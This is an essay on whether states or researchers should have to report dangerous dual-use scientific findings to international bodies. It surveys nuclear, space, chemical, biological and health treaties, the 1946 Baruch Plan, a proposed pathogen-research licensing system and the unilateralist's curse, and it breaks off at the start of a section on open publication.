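# Reporting dangerous scientific discoveries to international authorities

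## What a duty to report a discovery consists of, and what treaties require now

A duty to report a dangerous discovery is a legal or political obligation to tell a named body about a scientific result that could help someone do serious harm. States have accepted related duties to report nuclear material, chemical stocks, space objects and disease outbreaks. Governments and scientists have not settled whether states or researchers should also have to report discoveries to an international body, which would judge how dangerous each one is and what should be done about it.

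Suppose a university virologist trying to improve a vaccine finds that an altered form of the virus evades every vaccine now in use. She did not set out to make a weapon and has not made one, but a hostile group that learned her method could use it to harm people. No treaty specifies whom, if anyone, she must tell, so she has to decide for herself. Publishing would help people who design better vaccines, but it would also help anyone who wants to defeat the present ones. She could instead go to her university's safety committee, the agency that funds her work, or a ministry. She could also ask a few colleagues what they would do, or say nothing.

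Her result is a dual-use finding, meaning a scientific result that serves peaceful ends but could also help someone cause serious harm or gain a military advantage. Arms-control treaties mostly cover activities (work carried on over time, such as a biodefence programme), materials such as plutonium or a nerve agent, and weapons. These all have a physical location, so an inspector can visit the laboratory or weigh the plutonium and compare the result with the records. A finding may exist only in a notebook and in somebody's head, and once a second person has understood it, no inspection can show that he has given it up. A government also can't know in advance when a finding will be made, whereas it knows at the start of the year which laboratories it runs.

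The treaties mainly require reports on activities rather than discoveries because the reports are meant to help states check compliance. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network that monitors the ban on biological weapons, explains that control regimes include reporting because nobody can assess compliance without information about the regulated activities. States have promised not to build certain weapons, and a description of their laboratories helps others judge whether they are keeping that promise. A report of one virologist's accidental discovery helps very little with that judgement, though it may matter much more to everyone's safety.

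### The parts of a duty to report

Any duty to report a discovery specifies who must report, what triggers the report, when it is due, who receives it, and what the recipient may do next. A weak choice on any of these points can turn a strict duty into a formality.

Treaties bind states, so the duty to report to an international body nearly always falls on the government rather than directly on the researcher. A government can report only what it knows, so the virologist's finding would reach an international body through a treaty only if a national law or grant condition made her tell a ministry and an official there understood what it meant.

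The trigger is the condition that makes something reportable. It may be a quantity of material, a type of laboratory, inclusion on a list, an event such as an outbreak, or a judgement about how much harm a finding might do. A trigger based on potential harm comes closest to what people fear, but the person applying it has the most to decide.

Prompt reporting matters more for findings than for facilities. When a state runs the same laboratory for years, little is lost if it reports on it only once a year, each spring. But a finding can go from a notebook to a public website within days, and after that whoever receives the report can no longer choose to keep the finding secret.

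The report may go to an international secretariat, the other parties to a treaty, or the public. Each choice carries a risk, because a full report of a dangerous finding spreads the finding. This is usually called an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A body that judges reports needs staff who understand them, and those staff then know what the virologist knows.

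The recipient's powers may range from filing the report to sending inspectors, imposing secrecy or ordering work to stop. A duty to report discoveries would be worth having because of appraisal, in which the recipient judges how dangerous a finding is and what should follow, but existing treaties mostly leave this out.

### Nuclear research and nuclear inventions

Nuclear law comes closest to imposing a duty to report research itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the older agreements, its inspectors mainly tracked the material. This left a gap because, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), engineers can develop some fuel-cycle processes to an advanced stage without using any nuclear material.

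The Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, closes part of the gap. Its text, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires a state that accepts it to make a declaration, a formal statement to the treaty body. Under Article 2, the state must give the location and a general description of research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, authorises or controls the work, anywhere in the world. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply this information, and only for work on enrichment, reprocessing or certain highly radioactive wastes. The state must also submit its approved plans for the fuel cycle for the next ten years, including planned research.

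Article 18 then excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". To decide what that exclusion covers, the IAEA suggests asking whether the research would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application relates directly to developing one of the fuel-cycle processes that the protocol names. A state should report the work if both answers are yes. For example, it should report a study of chemical reaction rates that contributes to a reprocessing method, but it need not report similar chemistry used to recover an isotope for medicine. The same test applies to computer simulations and feasibility studies.

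The exclusion of basic research is reasonable for an agency that looks for hidden weapons programmes, but it can leave dangerous discoveries unreported. Nuclear fission was discovered through basic research in 1938. Under the present test, no government would have had to report it until someone set out to build a reactor.

Even for research that passes the test, the declaration describes the project more than its results. The IAEA asks for the title, the state's connection with the work, the objectives, how far the team has met them, and the intended use, and says it needs no technical detail. Its sample entries are for an imaginary country, Ruritania, where a government laboratory is using private money to study whether a new enrichment technique is feasible. The entry gives the address, the aim and the planned end date. One sample update does record a conclusion, that some nuclear data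 were too poor for the researchers' purpose, but it does so to explain why the project will run late.

A state must submit its first declaration within 180 days after the protocol enters into force for it, then submit updates by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. It could therefore lawfully wait until May 2026 to report a result from January 2025 to the IAEA.

After receiving a declaration, the agency may ask for clarification. Article 4 bars it from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", but it may visit a declared research site to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally on 24 hours' notice and after giving the state a chance to explain. The state can ask for "managed access", which keeps sensitive or commercial information out of the inspectors' sight. Each year the agency tells the state what it has concluded. The agency judges whether the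 state has concealed something, so a state that openly declares an alarming line of research has fully met its obligation on that point. The protocol gives the agency no power to halt a project, classify a result or decide who may read one.

States with nuclear weapons choose which of these measures to accept. In its version of the protocol, the UK agreed to declare fuel-cycle research only if it is done for or with a state without nuclear weapons, or is otherwise relevant to one.

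An older, less familiar rule is closer to the virologist's case because an invention triggers it. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, dates from 1957 and has the same members as the European Union. Article 16 of its treaty, in the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), covers patent applications on "specifically nuclear" subjects. When an inventor files one, the member state must ask whether she agrees to share its contents with the European Commission. If she agrees, the state sends them within three months of filing. If she refuses, the state must still tell the Commission within those three months that the application exists. The Commission then has two months to demand the contents. If it does, the state asks the inventor again, and if she still refuses, it must send them anyway within 18 months of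 filing. For inventions that are not specifically nuclear but are essential to nuclear energy, the state reports only that an unpublished application exists, and supplies the contents within two months if the Commission asks.

The Commission can therefore obtain an unpublished technical result against its author's wishes. It must keep the result confidential and may use it only for documentation, unless the inventor consents to wider use or a licensing procedure allows it.

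Under Article 25, a member state that passes on an application states, where appropriate, what security grading it needs for defence reasons and for how long. The Commission and the other member states must then protect the information accordingly. The state of origin may refuse to let it be shared at all, but only for defence reasons. Article 24 covers information from the Community's own research programme. If the Commission thinks that disclosure could harm the defence interests of any member state, it applies a provisional grading and immediately informs all of them. They then have three months to request that the grading be kept, changed or lifted, and the highest grading requested prevails. After that, only a unanimous vote of the Council, the body of member governments, can alter the grading, so one government can keep information secret even if all the others object. A government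 that has an invention classified must compensate the applicant for any damage, under its national law.

This is appraisal in the full sense, because a body judges how dangerous the information is and its judgment has a legal effect. But its reach is small. The chapter is titled "Dissemination of information", and its main purpose is to get nuclear know-how into use across the Community. Article 16 requires nothing if an inventor never files for a patent, and the treaty's general procedure for exchanging research results is voluntary. The appraisal covers only harm to the defence interests of the member states, so a finding that endangered only outsiders would not qualify.

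### Discoveries and results in space

Article V of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* requires states to inform one another or the UN Secretary-General immediately of any phenomena they discover in outer space that could endanger the life or health of astronauts. The duty arises on discovery, with no minimum quantity, list of covered phenomena or yearly reporting cycle. UNOOSA, the UN space office that handles these notices for the Secretary-General, uses milder wording in *Space Treaty Implementation*, where it writes that Article V "allows" states to provide such information.

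Such a notice would probably concern a natural hazard, such as radiation. A state gains little by hiding one, and other states cannot do much harm with the information. A weapon-relevant finding differs on both counts, so Article V is poor evidence that states would accept a similar duty to report such findings.

Article XI has a wider scope and looser terms. States that conduct activities in space agree to inform the Secretary-General, the public and the international scientific community of the "nature, conduct, locations and results" of those activities. *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (International Institute of Space Law, 2026) interprets "results" to include scientific findings and data as well as accidents and lessons learnt. On that reading, Article XI is one of the few treaty provisions that cover scientific discoveries.

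However, states must provide the information only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and each state decides for itself what that means. The institute concludes that Article XI "is not strictly a mandatory reporting regime" and rests on an expectation of good faith. The treaty sets no format or deadline. States have made just over sixty submissions under it in almost six decades. They seldom report military missions, and when they disclose a dual-use mission, they usually describe its civilian side. Some submissions concern the safety of nuclear power sources, which states assess before launch.

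Article XI requires the Secretary-General to pass the information on "immediately and effectively". The drafters wanted openness and gave nobody the job of judging whether a result should be circulated. If a state reported a dangerous finding this way, the UN would have to help spread it.

### Chemicals, biology and disease

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires the most thorough declarations of any disarmament treaty. Article III gives a state 30 days from joining to declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and any laboratories and test sites used mainly to develop such weapons at any time since 1946. Each year the state must also report on peaceful work with chemicals listed in the convention's schedules and on larger chemical plants (Article VI), and provide information on its programmes to protect against chemical attack (Article X). The reports go to the Organisation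 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, whose inspectors routinely visit declared sites and can visit an undeclared one if another member demands it.

Discovering a new and very poisonous compound does not by itself trigger a duty to declare it under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, so using the compound in a shell would be illegal. But the duty to declare peaceful work depends mostly on whether the chemical is listed and on the quantity involved. Laboratories can make even the most tightly controlled chemicals for research without declaring the work if the amounts are small enough.

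There is no international inspectorate for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2017) points out that the convention does not ban research on defensive measures. The convention's text contains no system of declarations, but the parties partly filled this gap in 1986 by agreeing to exchange information each year through confidence-building measures (CBMs).

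States have a political obligation to submit the forms for these confidence-building measures (CBMs), but no one has the task of checking them. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) reasons that participation is required because the parties decided by consensus that they "are to implement" the measures. Ten years later, the head of the convention's small support unit told a meeting in Geneva that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed for assessing compliance, according to the United Nations' transcript *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025).

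The six forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year. Form A has two parts on research. The first covers laboratories with the highest level of containment, which handle pathogens that usually have no effective treatment or vaccine. The state gives each laboratory's name, location and scope, and a general description of its work. The second covers national biodefence programmes. The state describes their aims and funding and summarises the research, including any work on what makes pathogens virulent. For each biodefence facility, it also lists the papers its staff published in the past year.

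The other forms are less directly about laboratory work. Form B covers unusual outbreaks of disease, Form E national laws, Form F past weapons and defence programmes, and Form G vaccine plants. (The parties abolished Form D in 2011 and have not changed the forms since.) Form C directly concerns findings. It encourages states to publish the results of biological research related to the convention and to keep basic research unclassified.

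The university virologist would probably not appear on any of these forms. Vaccine research like hers seldom needs a laboratory with the highest level of containment, and she does not work for a biodefence programme. If she did, the forms would list her laboratory, and her paper if she had already published it, but they would not include a finding she withheld because it was dangerous.

States send the forms to the support unit, which makes them available to the other parties. In 2025 about 65 per cent of the submitting states restricted their returns to fellow members, and the rest let the public read them. At a workshop in late 2024 the unit polled national officials who deal with the convention. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 7 per cent said they read other countries' returns regularly and 29 per cent said they never did. The sample is small and the unit warned that it might not be representative,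 but the respondents had a professional reason to read the returns. Officials also complained to the unit that they often lack legal authority to demand the information the forms require from other bodies in their own country, which is a weakness of any duty placed on a state when a laboratory holds the knowledge.

*BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, likewise lists a "dearth of analysis" and restricted access among the reasons the returns have had limited value, along with low participation and doubts about their accuracy. In the 1990s the parties negotiated a stricter protocol but never adopted it. Under the draft of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1999), each state would have declared listed activities and facilities to a new organisation, so the protocol would have collected the same kind of information as the CBMs. Participants at the 2025 Geneva meeting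 were still discussing whether some of the CBMs might one day become declarations of that sort.

Health law sets the shortest deadlines for reporting, and the body that receives the reports does the most with them. Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, requires a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of events that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern. The state has 48 hours to assess an urgent event on its territory and a further 24 to notify WHO, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Officials use a short set of criteria in an annex to decide whether an event must be reported. Events caused by contaminated food, chemicals or radiation count as well as infections. The state must send the information it has, such as laboratory results, numbers of cases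 and deaths, and the measures it has taken. WHO staff then assess the event and offer technical help, and the Director-General determines, on the advice of an expert committee, whether it is an international emergency.

Governments have agreed to this procedure, in which an international body appraises a danger within days, but only an event triggers it. If the altered virus escaped and people in the city fell ill, the virologist's government would have at most three days to notify WHO. While the virus stays in her freezer, the regulations, as ordinarily read, don't require a report. A lawyer could argue that making a vaccine-resistant virus is itself an event, since the regulations' definition includes an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. But the criteria for notification concern public impact, international spread and restrictions on travel or trade, which fit an outbreak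 much better than an experiment. WHO itself reviews research proposals only for smallpox, under resolutions of its member states rather than the regulations.

### Weapon reviews stay at home

Another treaty rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, may at first look like a duty to examine dangerous discoveries. The protocol is a 1977 treaty on the law of war and is unrelated to the IAEA's protocol. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because the duty begins at the stage of study, it can apply before a device exists.

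The state carries out this review itself, usually through lawyers in its defence ministry. Article 36 names no recipient, sets no deadline and creates no body that could hear an appeal. Article 84 of the same treaty obliges the parties to send one another the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, so a government that passes a law on weapon reviews must send the others its text. It does not have to tell them the outcome of any review, or even that one took place, presumably because this would show its rivals what it was building.

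The review also determines whether using a weapon would be lawful, not how dangerous the virologist's finding is, and a lawful weapon can be very dangerous. It begins only once somebody treats the finding as a possible means of warfare, so Article 36 does not apply to her result while she is working on a vaccine.

### What the duties leave out

The table sets out the existing rules by their parts.

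| Provision | Who reports | Trigger | When | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol, Article 2 | State | Applied fuel-cycle research, even without nuclear material | Within 180 days, then by 15 May each year | IAEA | Ask for clarification; visit to resolve a question |
| Euratom Treaty, Articles 16 and 25 | Member state | Patent application on a nuclear subject | 3 months, or 18 if the inventor refuses | European Commission | Demand the contents; keep them confidential; apply the grading that the state of origin requires |
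| Euratom Treaty, Article 24 | European Commission | Community research that could harm a member's defence interests | At once; members reply within 3 months | Member states | Keep, raise or lift the secrecy grading |
| *Outer Space Treaty*, Article V | State | Discovery of a danger to astronauts | Immediately | Other states or the UN Secretary-General | Nothing specified |
| *Outer Space Treaty*, Article XI | State | Space activities and their results, as far as feasible | No deadline | UN Secretary-General, scientists and the public | Disseminate |
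| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles III, VI and X | State | Weapons, listed chemicals, certain plants, protective programmes | Within 30 days of joining, then yearly | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Inspect |
| Biological Weapons Convention, CBMs | State | High-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, outbreaks, vaccine plants | By 15 April each year | Other parties, through the support unit | Read the returns |
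| International Health Regulations, Article 6 | State | Event that may become an international health emergency | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify | WHO | Assess; advise; declare an emergency |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Nobody | New weapon or method of warfare | No report due | None | Not applicable |

These duties do not add up to a general duty to report, because no row of the table combines their strong features. Only WHO and the Euratom bodies have real power to appraise what they receive, and they act on outbreaks, nuclear patents and the Community's own research. Article XI has the widest claim on scientific results, but it lets each state decide how much to disclose, and whatever is disclosed goes to everyone. The IAEA's protocol covers research that inspectors could not detect by following nuclear material, but it excludes basic research. None of these duties requires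 a researcher to tell an international body anything.

The gap is most obvious in biology. The National Academies found in 2017 that no single international institution had the mandate or capacity to oversee dual use research of concern (DURC), and that none was giving it systematic attention. DURC is the US policy term for life-science research whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm with little or no modification. WHO published guidance on the responsible use of the life sciences in 2022, but it is voluntary and creates no duty to report.

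There are broadly four views on what should fill the gap. Some people want compulsory appraisal, in which states or researchers would have to report militarily significant or dangerous findings to an international body that would decide what to do about them. Others would publish findings to everyone, arguing that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the secret and slows defence. A third group would have researchers report to their own governments, which have the laws, cleared staff and money that an international body would lack. A fourth would leave the judgement to scientists, who understand a finding first and can still decide not to pursue it.

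## The case for compulsory appraisal by an international body

Supporters of compulsory appraisal point out that a dangerous finding can harm people who had no say in how it was handled. If the virologist publishes and someone misuses her method, an epidemic could cross borders within days. She, her university and her government may all judge carefully, but none of them answers to the people abroad who would fall ill. An international body could weigh those people's interests and compare findings from laboratories in different countries. But it can appraise only the findings it receives, and the scientists who are most confident that a finding is harmless are the least likely to submit it voluntarily. Supporters therefore want submission to be compulsory.

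### The atomic plans of 1946

The most ambitious plan of this kind began in January 1946, when the US government asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Dean Acheson, a US official, oversaw their work, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

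Most people who had thought about the problem wanted states to renounce atomic bombs and let international inspectors check that they kept their word. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously concluded that this would fail. Much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would mostly be visiting lawful plants and trying to guess what the owners intended. One estimate was that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. Good engineers would not want such a dreary job. Each country would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to start secret work of its own.

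The consultants also objected that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of the principle on which it worked. A state that made a discovery could use it to hide from inspectors who had not made it. The consultants concluded that the controlling agency had to be at least as inventive and well informed as anyone who might try to evade it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, and run every plant that made material suitable for bombs. States and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler. Since only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine would be a warning sign, and inspectors would not have to work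 out what it was for.

The consultants wanted the Authority to encourage research and leave nearly all of it to universities, companies and governments, but only the Authority would study atomic explosives. If a new material turned out to be usable in a bomb, they wrote, the Authority "should be the first to know", so that it could extend the controls. It would learn of such discoveries mainly through its own laboratories and its cooperation with others, rather than by waiting for outsiders to report them. It would keep revising which work it classed as safe or dangerous as the science changed.

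This plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, so that controlling uranium meant controlling the bomb. The consultants acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also thought that people might never reproduce on Earth the conditions in which the sun fuses light nuclei. The United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, but it needed a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would still have covered it. Biology has no equivalent of uranium, because pathogens reproduce and the equipment for altering them is in ordinary use in medicine and farming. Applying the 1946 argument to the virologist therefore requires controlling the research itself.

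Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the plan to the United Nations in June. In his speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the main design, including the Authority's "sole and exclusive right" to do research on atomic explosives. States and their citizens could do other atomic research under licence. Baruch emphasized punishment much more than the consultants had. The treaty would fix penalties in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. In its history of the episode, Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the original plan as relying on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

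A majority of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which received these proposals, accepted much of the American reasoning. In the *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946), members agreed that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel and that peaceful and military activities were closely related. Their second report, of September 1947, proposed to prohibit "nations and persons" from research and development on atomic weapons, according to the Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949). Military bases would not be exempt from inspection, though inspectors would need a warrant or the state's special consent to enter private or restricted places. A ban like this is aimed at people who set out to build weapons. It gives less guidance to a university physicist who finds a new route to a bomb by accident, and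 she is in the same position as the virologist.

The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. Five days after Baruch spoke, its delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram. Only the United States had any stocks, and Baruch had offered to give them up only once a control system was working. Soviet delegates also refused to surrender the veto, and they regarded international ownership of mines and plants as interference in their economy. In 1947 they proposed their own control system. According to the summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947), inspectors would examine mines and plants, check accounts of atomic material and investigate suspected violations. The American consultants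 had rejected a similar arrangement as unworkable. The Commission adopted its second report with the Soviet Union voting against and Poland abstaining, and the plan went no further.

An agreement may never have been within reach. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Because the Authority never existed, nobody learned whether it would have appraised research well. The talks did expose a difficulty for any such body: a country in the lead gives up more by disclosing than the others do. Acheson's committee thought that the information needed just to discuss the plan at the UN might save a well-equipped country as much as one of the five years it would need to build a bomb.

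### A licensing system for biology

In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that they had made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. People immediately asked whether a similar change would make smallpox more dangerous. Ian Ramshaw, one of the lead researchers, later called for an international committee to advise scientists who get unexpectedly dangerous results. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), Elisa Harris and John Steinbruner, arms-control specialists at the University of Maryland, describe the case and argue that national rules can't deal with research spread across so many countries. In 2002 the journals of the American Society for Microbiology received 224 manuscripts involving pathogens on the US control list, and 115 of them had authors from outside the United States.

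Their group had been working on an alternative since before the mailed anthrax attacks of 2001. *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues, 2007), a monograph with the same title as the article, set out a full design called the Biological Research Security System. A treaty would bind university, company and government laboratories to the system, which would sort research by how dangerous it was and send only the most dangerous to an international body.

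| Tier | Research covered | Reviewer | Time allowed for a decision | US researchers in this tier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential concern | Work that could make an otherwise unthreatening agent destructive; lower-risk work with listed agents | Local committee of at least 5 | 45 days | 2,119 |
| Moderate concern | Work with listed agents or their relatives, especially if it would make them better weapons | National authority, with committees of up to 20 | 60 days | 133 |
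| Extreme concern | Work with eradicated diseases such as smallpox or with the most dangerous known pathogens, or work that could create something significantly worse | International authority, with committees of up to 15 | 45 days | 185 |

The last column comes from the group's survey of articles published in the United States between 2000 and mid-2005. Another 137 researchers would have had projects in more than one tier.

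The tier depends on the pathogen as well as the experiment. Suppose the virologist had planned from the start to make her virus resist a vaccine. If the virus were on the control list, her project would go to the international authority. If it were unlisted but in the same family as a listed virus, the national authority would decide. If it were neither, her project would fit the general description of the lowest tier, but vaccine resistance is not among the activities listed there. Steinbruner and colleagues used the US list as an illustration and expected the international authority to draw up and update an agreed list.

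The virologist and her laboratory would each need a licence before she could propose a project in any of the three tiers. To get hers, she would have to show that she was technically qualified, complete training in how others might misuse her work, and pass a background check. Secretaries and cleaners in licensed buildings would go through a simpler check. Personal licences would last up to five years and laboratory licences up to ten.

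She would then fill in a questionnaire describing the project, its purpose, its expected benefits and risks, and any other way of getting the same information. The reviewers would work through a common set of questions. Does the pathogen she wants to make already exist in nature, or is it likely to arise there? Could she reach the same result with safer materials? Would her results help someone defeat existing vaccines? The local committee could approve the project, ask her to redesign it, suggest a more secure laboratory or pass it up to the national authority. At the international level, a project that raised new policy questions would also need approval from the executive body, made up of selected governments.

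These reviews take place before the work begins, which is a strength because a committee can still change the experiment before it produces a discovery that can't be undone. But the system therefore mainly appraises plans, while the virologist's problem is an unexpected result. A short provision deals with her case. If a locally approved project produces unexpected results that meet the criteria for a higher tier, the scientist must work with the national or international body on a plan for handling the sensitive information and materials. This comes close to a duty to report a discovery, but it applies only to people already in the system, so a scientist whose project had seemed too harmless to need review would have no such duty.

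The group favored openness by default. Reviewers would restrict the results of an approved project only in rare cases, using criteria adapted from a 1982 US National Academy of Sciences report about Soviet access to American research. The technology would have to be moving quickly from basic science to application, and either have a direct military use or involve dual-use production methods. Releasing the results would have to give a would-be weapon-maker a significant capability in the near term. The same information must not be available from another unsecured source, and the restriction must not seriously hamper public health work. Anyone with a legitimate need could still see the restricted results, whatever their nationality, if they accepted rules on sharing them.

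Reviewers themselves would see much more, because for projects in the top tier the international authority's right to relevant information would override both commercial secrecy and national security. No government has accepted anything like this for its biodefence laboratories, and Steinbruner and colleagues conceded that companies and defence ministries would resist it most. The authority would also monitor the work after approving it. Its staff could read laboratory notebooks, interview researchers and take samples, and it could suspend scientists who strayed far from the approved plan.

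### Scientists' objections and the group's replies

Many scientists disliked the idea. In *Science police needed?*, a news article on the proposal, Peg Brickley described Steinbruner as used to a strong negative reaction when he presents it. She noted that even voluntary self-regulation drew criticism from the same community. Researchers value the freedom to follow a question wherever it leads, and much of the benefit of biology has come from that freedom.

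The group replied that the burden would be light for nearly everyone. By its count, the system would have affected less than 1 per cent of US research publications involving bacteria, viruses or prions. This is good evidence that most academic biologists would never deal with the international authority. It is weaker evidence about the total burden, because the survey counted only published work and so missed unpublished company research and secret government research. The group itself considered secret threat-assessment programmes a serious danger.

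Critics also said that anyone who wanted to make a weapon would ignore the rules. The group answered that malice is only part of the problem. Well-meaning scientists can misjudge the consequences of their work, and most will admit that this can happen. Those who accept that they might be wrong have a reason to want a second opinion. Routine disclosure would also make deliberate violations easier to notice, because reviewers could check a laboratory's records against published papers, patent applications and its partners' records. The reply works well for honest mistakes, but it holds against a determined state only if nearly every major country joins, which the group assumed without showing it to be likely.

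Reviewers could also abuse their power by leaking a company's secrets, blocking a rival's project or refusing a licence for political reasons. Steinbruner and colleagues took this more seriously than cheating and expected it to be the harder problem in the long run. They proposed penalties for unauthorised disclosure and a right to challenge refusals in national courts, but acknowledged that a national court overturning an international refusal would create an operational problem for the whole system. If courts could not overturn refusals, however, scientists would have little protection from a bad decision.

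The group's best evidence that scientists and governments might accept such a system was smallpox research. Since 1999, a WHO committee has had to approve work with the live virus, which only one laboratory in the United States and one in Russia may hold. As of 2007, no scientist in either country was known to have violated the committee's recommendations, although these were only politically binding. Approval was slow because both the committee and the WHO's member states reviewed projects, and each met once a year. The system covered one virus in two laboratories, so it is weak evidence of how an authority would cope with thousands of laboratories.

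### The unilateralist's curse

The arguments so far rest on the idea that people make fewer dangerous mistakes when they judge together than when each acts alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, philosophers then at Oxford, gave this idea a formal basis in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a much more contagious form of a deadly virus. Most of them think publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the result at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

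In their model, several people hold the same finding and any one of them can release it. Each estimates the net benefit of publication, with some error, and publishes if her estimate is positive. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic holder, and the more holders there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the truth. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish.

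Suppose that publishing would in fact be harmful, and that each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten holders of a dangerous finding each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly publishing it, the probability that all ten stay silent is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the finding gets out about 40 per cent of the time. With twenty holders, it gets out 64 per cent of the time. If the ten holders instead voted, and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong publication would fall to about three in a million.

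That last figure is much too optimistic, because it assumes that the holders' errors are independent. Scientists in one field have similar training and read the same papers, so they tend to overlook the same things. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a wrong publication would be 5 per cent whether they voted or acted alone. Real groups fall between full independence and identical errors. These shared blind spots are a reason to put security and public health experts on a review committee alongside biologists, as the Maryland group proposed.

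The calculation also assumes that publication is harmful. When publication would do good, it helps that each holder can act alone, because a single scientist who sees the benefit can publish despite the caution of nine others. A body that needed unanimous consent would make the opposite mistake. If each of ten members had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the body would suppress a useful finding about 40 per cent of the time. An international body in which every government held a veto would have this problem.

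Compliance also matters. If eight of the ten holders follow the body's judgement and two ignore it, there is still a chance of nearly 10 per cent that one of the two wrongly publishes. The body's staff also become holders, which adds a risk of leaks. And if another laboratory is about to make and publish the same discovery, a correct decision to withhold it delays publication only briefly.

The philosophers call their own remedy a principle of conformity. Someone who could act alone should reduce her likelihood of doing so to the level that would be best for the group. The holders might talk to one another or vote. If they can't communicate, each can demand stronger evidence before publishing. In the ten-person case, each would have to cut her chance of a mistake from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent to bring the overall risk back to 5 per cent.

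None of this requires a treaty, so the curse supports collective judgement more directly than it supports a compulsory international body. A supporter of such a body must also argue that the holders work in different countries, often don't know of one another, and won't all hold back voluntarily. This is plausible when rival laboratories are racing towards the same result, but much less so on the day of the virologist's discovery, when she may be the only holder in the world. At that point her main risk is her own misjudgement, which a few trusted colleagues could reduce.

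### Appraisal without a duty to report

Governments have been more willing to let an international body assess science in general than to send it particular findings. In 1988 the UN General Assembly, in resolution 43/77 A, asked the Secretary-General to follow scientific and technological developments, especially those with possible military uses, and to evaluate their effect on international security with the help of experts. He reported in 1990. The Assembly returned to the subject in 2017, and since 2018 the Secretary-General has issued regular reports on current developments and their possible effects on security and disarmament.

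These reports appraise whole fields, such as biotechnology or materials science, and rely on published work and what governments choose to contribute. They can alert diplomats to a trend, and they create no new secrets that could leak. But a finding is normally public by the time it appears in one. The science review mechanism that states have discussed for the Biological Weapons Convention would likewise assess developments without obliging anyone to report a discovery.

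An earlier proposal, for weapons, came from some delegations at the diplomatic conference in Geneva that drafted Additional Protocol I between 1974 and 1977. They wanted more than the national reviews that Article 36 now requires, and proposed a standing committee of states to consider proposals for banning or restricting particular conventional weapons on humanitarian grounds. The committee would have made recommendations, which could have led to new agreements. It would have considered only weapons that a state brought to its attention, and nobody would have had a duty to report a weapon still in development. Even so, the proposal failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the final plenary. The delegates instead recommended a separate conference on conventional weapons, which led to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under that convention, states negotiate restrictions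 on one type of weapon at a time.

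## The case for publishing dangerous findings to everyone

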